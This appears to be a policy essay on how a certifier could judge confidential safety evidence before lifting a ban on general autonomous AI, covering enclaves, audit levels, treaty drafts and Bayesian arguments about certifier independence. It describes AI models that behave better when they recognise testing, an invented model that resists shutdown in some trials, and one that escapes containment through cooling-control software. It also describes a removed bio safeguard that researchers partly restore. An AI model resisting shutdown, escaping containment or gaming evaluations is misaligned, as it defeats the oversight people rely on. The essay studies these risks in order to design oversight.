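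The company must post all its commitments before anyone chooses the sample, or it could correct the documents that inspectors were about to open. It should also not influence the choice. The inspectors could draw numbers in public so that outsiders could see that nobody had steered the inspectors away from an awkward document.

The 81% figure assumes that inspectors recognise a false document when they read it. If they miss half of the false documents they open, the chance of catching the company falls to about 55%. This is a reason to send specialists who can repeat a test, as well as auditors who can check whether the paperwork is complete.

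### What a valid result leaves unanswered

These tools can prove that a stated test was run on a stated model, but not that the test measures safety. Bicakci makes the same distinction about software that scores grant applications, where attestation can confirm which model and scoring rules an agency used but not that its decision was fair. For example, the lowest option in Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6 covered everything up to a 50% chance, and counting the answers perfectly in an enclave would not have changed that.

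Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous in one in every million conversations, a test with 10,000 random questions has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. A more capable model might also recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual. In either case, the score could be misleading even if the enclave reported it accurately.

Fixed questions are also a poor test of a system that acts on its own for weeks. Its most worrying behaviour may appear only when it can use the internet or control other computers, and an enclave protects secrets partly by restricting outside contact. Testers could simulate the internet inside the enclave, but the system might behave differently on the real one.

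Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tried to alter its own software, because the hashes would no longer match. But in their description, the chip calculates the hashes as the software loads, so it might not detect a change made later. Until someone has tested the idea, a certifier should not rely on an enclave to contain a dangerous system.

A certifier would still need people to read the unredacted reports and question the company's staff, because a fixed test doesn't allow follow-up questions when an answer is unexpected. It should also let outsiders judge the quality of its tests. After each round, it could publish a random tenth of the less hazardous questions and replace them. Scientists could then judge whether the questions were too easy without seeing the model or the rest of the test.

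## A worked procedure for lifting a ban on general autonomous AI

Secure enclaves and commitments can protect a secret file, but someone still has to decide who may read it, who may object and what the public learns. Proposals for an AI halt include some rules for these decisions, mostly for the years when the halt is in force. They contain much less about how it would end.

### What halt proposals do with confidential evidence

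The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

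A developer who wants approval for a training run must show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data. The body's staff read these under supervision, a log records what they open, and inspectors cannot take any data out of the building. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The technical body can refuse approval if the developer does not give enough access.

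Other clauses also protect secrets. At sensitive sites, the technical body can rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors. Inspectors who visit a suspected site may share only information relevant to the treaty. The United States and China would also place auditors inside some high-risk organisations, and reports on their findings must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. A variant, *Article IX* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use auditors from a single international agency instead.

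Two clauses in MIRI's draft seem to conflict. Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Article XIII allows governments only a summary of the body's tests on a model and bars them from using models they did not train. The draft does not settle which rule would apply if China asked for a copy of an American company's training code.

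The draft contains almost nothing about evidence for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions, including a research field with years of success on alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. But none of the fifteen articles listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names a body to decide whether the world has met those conditions. Presumably the United States and China would raise the limits by consensus, as they would make any other amendment. They would have to explain a proposed amendment to the other member states, but no article requires them to publish the evidence, the reviewers' names or any dissent.

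The technical body's director may publish detailed information if this could reduce the chance of human extinction, but is not required to. A country that attacks another's data centre under the treaty must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. Those who decide to let superintelligence go ahead should explain their decision at least as fully.

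*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how such an agreement would end. Finke looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He warns that even when a condition is clear, it may be hard to produce evidence that every signatory trusts. Companies would also try to satisfy the condition "irrespective of the intent behind it". He recommends that the signatories set up a new organisation at the start to specify the conditions after a fixed period. That organisation could write its disclosure rules before any company had a product waiting for approval.

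*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, but Finke doubts that the methods for enforcing a limit would overlap much with those for deciding when to relax it.

A halt could also make some safety evidence illegal to publish. MIRI's draft prohibits publishing banned research, which could include methods that make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The campaign group PauseAI also suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms. If the method that made a model safe also made training cheaper, the developer might have to keep it secret.

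### How much access each level of audit needs

A certifier cannot judge a secret file without enough access to the company that wrote it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they are frank about what each level would miss. The dates in the table are the authors' estimates from January 2026. For the top two levels, they assume that significant investment begins soon.

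| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Questions to the model, plus limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings, internal documents and staff interviews | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
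| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not say which level a decision to lift a ban would need. AAL-2 seems too weak, because its auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high. That leaves AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible when they wrote. A certifier that had to decide before AAL-4 was ready could keep the ban or allow only a limited release.

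In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. Evaluators may have plenty of one and little of another. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the deepest access might suit cases where a decision to deploy a model depends on the results, which would include lifting a ban.

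Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives them more information that could leak. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out details of its design. One who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Temporary accounts, access logs and supervised reading rooms reduce these risks. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

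### An invented application

No government or agency uses the procedure below. It draws on the cases in nuclear inspection, licensing, sanctions, virus research and AI. The company, its file and all the numbers are invented.

A company wants to release one general autonomous system. Before it applies, the certifier publishes the tests the system must pass and names the five people who will vote. The certifier also appoints an advocate to argue for keeping the ban and a disclosure officer, who decides what stays secret but has no vote on safety. The company freezes the model and posts a commitment to every document, including three that are hard to publish, so that nobody can swap one later.

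### The training method

The company claims that its model accepts being switched off because its training included thousands of simulated interruptions. A senior manager signs a statement explaining how rivals could copy the method within months.

The disclosure officer agrees that most of the document is proprietary. She releases the general idea, because other researchers have already published it. She also finds a passage describing a method that would cut the cost of training by a third. The method could help someone build a forbidden system with fewer chips, so she classifies the passage as hazardous as well as proprietary.

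Three cleared reviewers and the advocate read the method in a room that the certifier runs. The advocate suspects that the interruptions don't cause the model's good behaviour. He asks the company to train two small models that are legal under the ban, one with the interruptions and one without. The model trained with interruptions resists shutdown in none of 2,000 trials, and the other resists in 31.

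This supports the company's claim, but it has limits. With no failures in 2,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The large model might also behave differently from the small ones. The certifier publishes this notice:

> The company trained its model on simulated interruptions. In a comparison of two small models, the one trained this way never resisted shutdown in 2,000 trials, while the other resisted 31 times. We have withheld the training data and a passage that would make training cheaper. Two reviewers accept the company's explanation. The third does not, because nobody has repeated the comparison with a model as large as this one.

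The third reviewer writes that last sentence herself, and the disclosure officer may remove only dangerous or proprietary details from it. The training data becomes public after three years unless the company shows that release would still harm it. The cost-cutting passage stays secret as long as the ban applies to other developers.

### The weakness in containment

Testers find that the model can reach the internet through software that controls the data centre's cooling. The company fixes its own system in nine days, but hospitals and other data centres use the same software.

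The company asks the disclosure officer to label the finding both proprietary and security-sensitive. She accepts only the second label, because the software belongs to another firm and the flaw is not a trade secret. She tells that firm about the flaw the same day. She also avoids formal classification so that foreign engineers can read the finding under a duty of secrecy once the company has made its repair.

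The advocate wants to know whether the company has fixed the general problem or only this example of it. He hires a team to attack the repaired system for four weeks. The team finds another route to the internet, though the company's monitors detect the escape after four minutes.

This creates a problem, because the published test requires "no known route to the internet". Two of the five voters want to interpret this as "no undetected route". Their argument might be good, but the certifier must publish the proposed interpretation and invite comments before the vote, to avoid a repeat of the secret exemptions for Iran.

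The public summary gives the number of routes, the time the monitors took and the state of the repairs, without naming the software. It also includes an engineer's objection that an agent could do serious damage in four minutes. The full finding becomes public 90 days after the software firm releases an update. If the firm has not released one after a year, the disclosure officer reviews the case, so a slow firm cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

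### The study of a failed safeguard

The company says it has removed the model's ability to help people make pathogens. Outside researchers restore part of that ability in 12 of 400 attempts, and their study includes the prompts and answers.

The disclosure officer classifies the prompts and answers as hazardous, but not the counts. The certifier keeps a single copy of the full study, which two of its specialists and the advocate read. The advocate cannot judge the biology himself, so he chooses a virologist, whom an independent official clears. The five voters read only the specialists' reports. This makes a leak less likely, but they have to vote without seeing the most important evidence.

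The certifier's specialists conclude that none of the 12 answers would work as written. The advocate's virologist agrees, but thinks a trained biologist could correct three of them. The public summary reports both opinions and the 12 successes in 400 attempts. It does not name the pathogen or describe the errors, since listing them would show a reader what to correct.

The prompts should not have a fixed release date. Instead, the certifier reviews them every two years to check whether vaccines or other defences have made them harmless. It publishes the result of each review, even if the prompts are still dangerous.

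The certifier should probably refuse the application on this evidence. The training evidence is encouraging and engineers may be able to fix the containment, but a safeguard that fails in 3% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can try hundreds of times. The company could apply again with a version that has never learned the dangerous biology.

### How much an approval should change someone's mind

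Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that lifting the ban is safe, and that the certifier approves 90% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, half of them safe, it would approve 450 safe systems and 25 unsafe ones. About 95% of its approvals (450 of 475) would be correct.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the certifier would say yes regardless of the evidence, perhaps because the government has already decided. It would approve 200 of the 1,000 applications this way, including 100 for unsafe systems. Among the other 800, it would approve 360 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. Of its 580 approvals, 460 would be for safe systems, or about 79%. If the chance of an automatic yes were 50%, the figure would be about 64%.

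The general formula is:

belief after a yes = pA / (pA + (1 − p)B)

where A = c + (1 − c)a and B = c + (1 − c)b

A and B are the overall chances of a yes for a safe and an unsafe system. The table explains the other letters.

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example | What could improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Belief that lifting is safe before the certifier decides | 50% | Public research that supports the system's safety |
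| a | Chance that an honest review approves a safe system | 90% | More time, and a chance for the company to correct mistakes |
| b | Chance that an honest review approves an unsafe system | 5% | Deeper access, better tests and a well-funded advocate |
| c | Chance that the certifier says yes regardless | 0%, 20% or 50% | Fixed terms, secure funding, named votes, and published dissents and refusals |

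Better testing cannot make up for a certifier that people suspect of bowing to pressure. If they see a 20% chance that the certifier would approve a system regardless of the test results, even tests that never miss an unsafe system raise their confidence that an approved system is safe only from 79% to 82%. Keeping the same tests but cutting that chance to 5% raises their confidence to 90%. The certifier might therefore gain more by protecting its members from dismissal than by running another round of tests.

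People who start out more doubtful will still be doubtful after an approval. Someone who begins at 10% would reach 67% if the certifier were certainly honest, but only 30% if there were a 20% chance that the certifier would approve regardless of the evidence. This is one reason to publish as much safety research as possible before anyone applies.

The numbers are hard to estimate. To estimate b, an outside body could secretly submit deliberately flawed applications to the certifier. The certifier would have to reject 59 in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it approves fewer than 5% of them, and real flaws might be harder to spot than planted ones. Nobody can measure c directly. A refusal that cost a powerful company a lot of money would be good evidence that c is low, though the certifier might still give way in a more important case.

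Even 95% confidence may be too low. If lifting the ban wrongly would do 1,000 times as much harm as lifting it rightly would do good, people should want to be more than 99.9% sure. Someone who starts at 50% could not become that sure from one certifier's approval, however good its tests were, if the certifier had more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving regardless of what they showed. That person would also need other evidence, such as public research, a separate review or a limited release.

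### Whether secret evidence may decide the case

A law could restrict the use of decisive secret evidence in two ways. A broad rule would stop the certifier from lifting the ban if the case for lifting it depended on anything the public could not see. A narrow rule would stop the certifier only if the case depended on evidence that no independent opponent had a fair chance to contest.

The broad rule has advantages. Scientists everywhere could check the decision, which they would need to do to reach the broad consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence demands. Companies could not put their weakest claims in the secret part of the file, and they would have a strong reason to look for proof they could publish. Finke discusses one possibility, in which an expert council asks for AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Anyone could check a published proof, but someone would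 still have to show that it described the real system.

But the rule might make the ban permanent even if somebody solved the safety problem, because some of the necessary tests produce material too hazardous to publish. A certifier persuaded by secret tests might also pretend that the public evidence was enough, and the public would be arguing about reasons that were not the basis for the decision.

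Waiting for publishable proof may also be dangerous if a rival can cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would catch up faster the later it started, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep cooperating for only 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both do safety research and can verify each other's work. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to 31.8 months.

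Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast, and they depend on assumptions about what each country values. Still, they weaken the argument that a certifier can always wait. Gan also describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. A certifier that spent those five years looking for publishable proof might find that the agreement had collapsed.

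The narrow rule avoids most of these problems, because an opponent can contest evidence without publishing it. In the invented application, the advocate's virologist read the dangerous answers and disagreed with the certifier about three of them. If the certifier had used only its own specialists, nobody would have questioned those three.

US nuclear licensing boards decide how much to discount classified evidence that nobody could challenge. As a rough illustration, suppose an honest certifier approves 5% of unsafe systems when someone can challenge the evidence and 25% when nobody can. By the formula, its approval would raise belief that a system is safe from 50% to 95% with a challenger, but only to 78% without one. That difference is too large to leave the discount to the certifier's discretion when the decision may be irreversible.

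To apply the narrow rule, the certifier could write its decision twice, once with the secret evidence and once without it. Suppose an intelligence agency reports that no hostile group knows about the flaw in the cooling software, but won't let the advocate read the report. Scher and colleagues note that agencies commonly share intelligence on condition that nobody passes it on, possibly even to an oversight body. If the certifier would still lift the ban without the report, the decision did not depend on it. Otherwise the ban should stay until the agency lets an independent critic read the report.

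Opponents should not be able to block a decision by refusing to read the evidence. The certifier could offer several critical organisations the chance to read it, and could go ahead if all of them declined, provided it had given them enough time and reasonable terms. An advocate would still have to examine the evidence in their place.

Secret evidence for keeping the ban needs a different rule. If an intelligence agency warns that a model is dangerous, it makes sense to keep the ban while someone checks it. But a government could use such a warning to protect a favoured company from competition. The applicant should therefore receive the gist of the warning, and the certifier should disregard the warning after a year if no independent reviewer has confirmed it.

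If a rival is cheating, a government may want to lift the ban immediately. It should do so openly on its own authority instead of asking the certifier to bend its rules.

### When rival states reject each other's reviewers

MIRI's draft requires both countries to approve the inspectors for a visit to a suspected site. This would protect secrets, but either country could delay a visit by rejecting every proposed inspector. A country could likewise delay a decision to lift the ban by rejecting every proposed reviewer.

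The two governments could choose reviewers from other countries by striking names from a list. If the list had 21 names and each side could remove seven, at least seven would remain. Neither side could fill the list with allies. It would be hard to find 21 people with enough expertise who did not depend on either country for money or computing power.

Rival reviewers also don't need to see every secret. In the hypothetical application, Chinese experts could write their own shutdown tests and run them in a secure enclave without reading the training method. They could examine the containment flaw after the company had repaired it. They could test the failed safeguard with their own prompts and see only how many succeeded. They would learn how the model behaved, but would have to rely on others to explain why.

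Each country could instead have its own certifier and lift the ban only if both certifiers approved. If each had a 20% chance of approving regardless, and their mistakes and pressures were unrelated, two approvals would raise belief from 50% to about 94%, compared with 79% for one. Rivalry helps because the pressure on an American certifier to approve an American product would not affect a Chinese one. The gain would disappear if both governments wanted the same deal.

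A rival's certifier might also refuse approval whatever the evidence shows. To discourage this, the treaty could require certifiers to justify any refusal by naming a specific failure or a further test that might change their decision. Governments would have more reason to be fair if each had a company waiting for the other's approval. Brundage and colleagues expect that treaty-grade audits would need several independently selected teams, and perhaps representatives from more than one country.

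If the two sides still cannot agree, the ban stays unless one of them withdraws. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and makes the departing country give up its large clusters of AI chips. Finke recommends only four months, so that a signatory can respond in time if an outsider starts to catch up. Under either timetable, a country could leave because of intelligence that nobody else had seen.

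Finke points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty require a departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. The withdrawal article in MIRI's draft mentions extraordinary events but does not require the state to explain them. Adding that requirement would give the other countries a claim they could investigate during the notice period. The departing state could show its most sensitive evidence to the reviewers left on the list of 21, who could then report whether it supported the claim.
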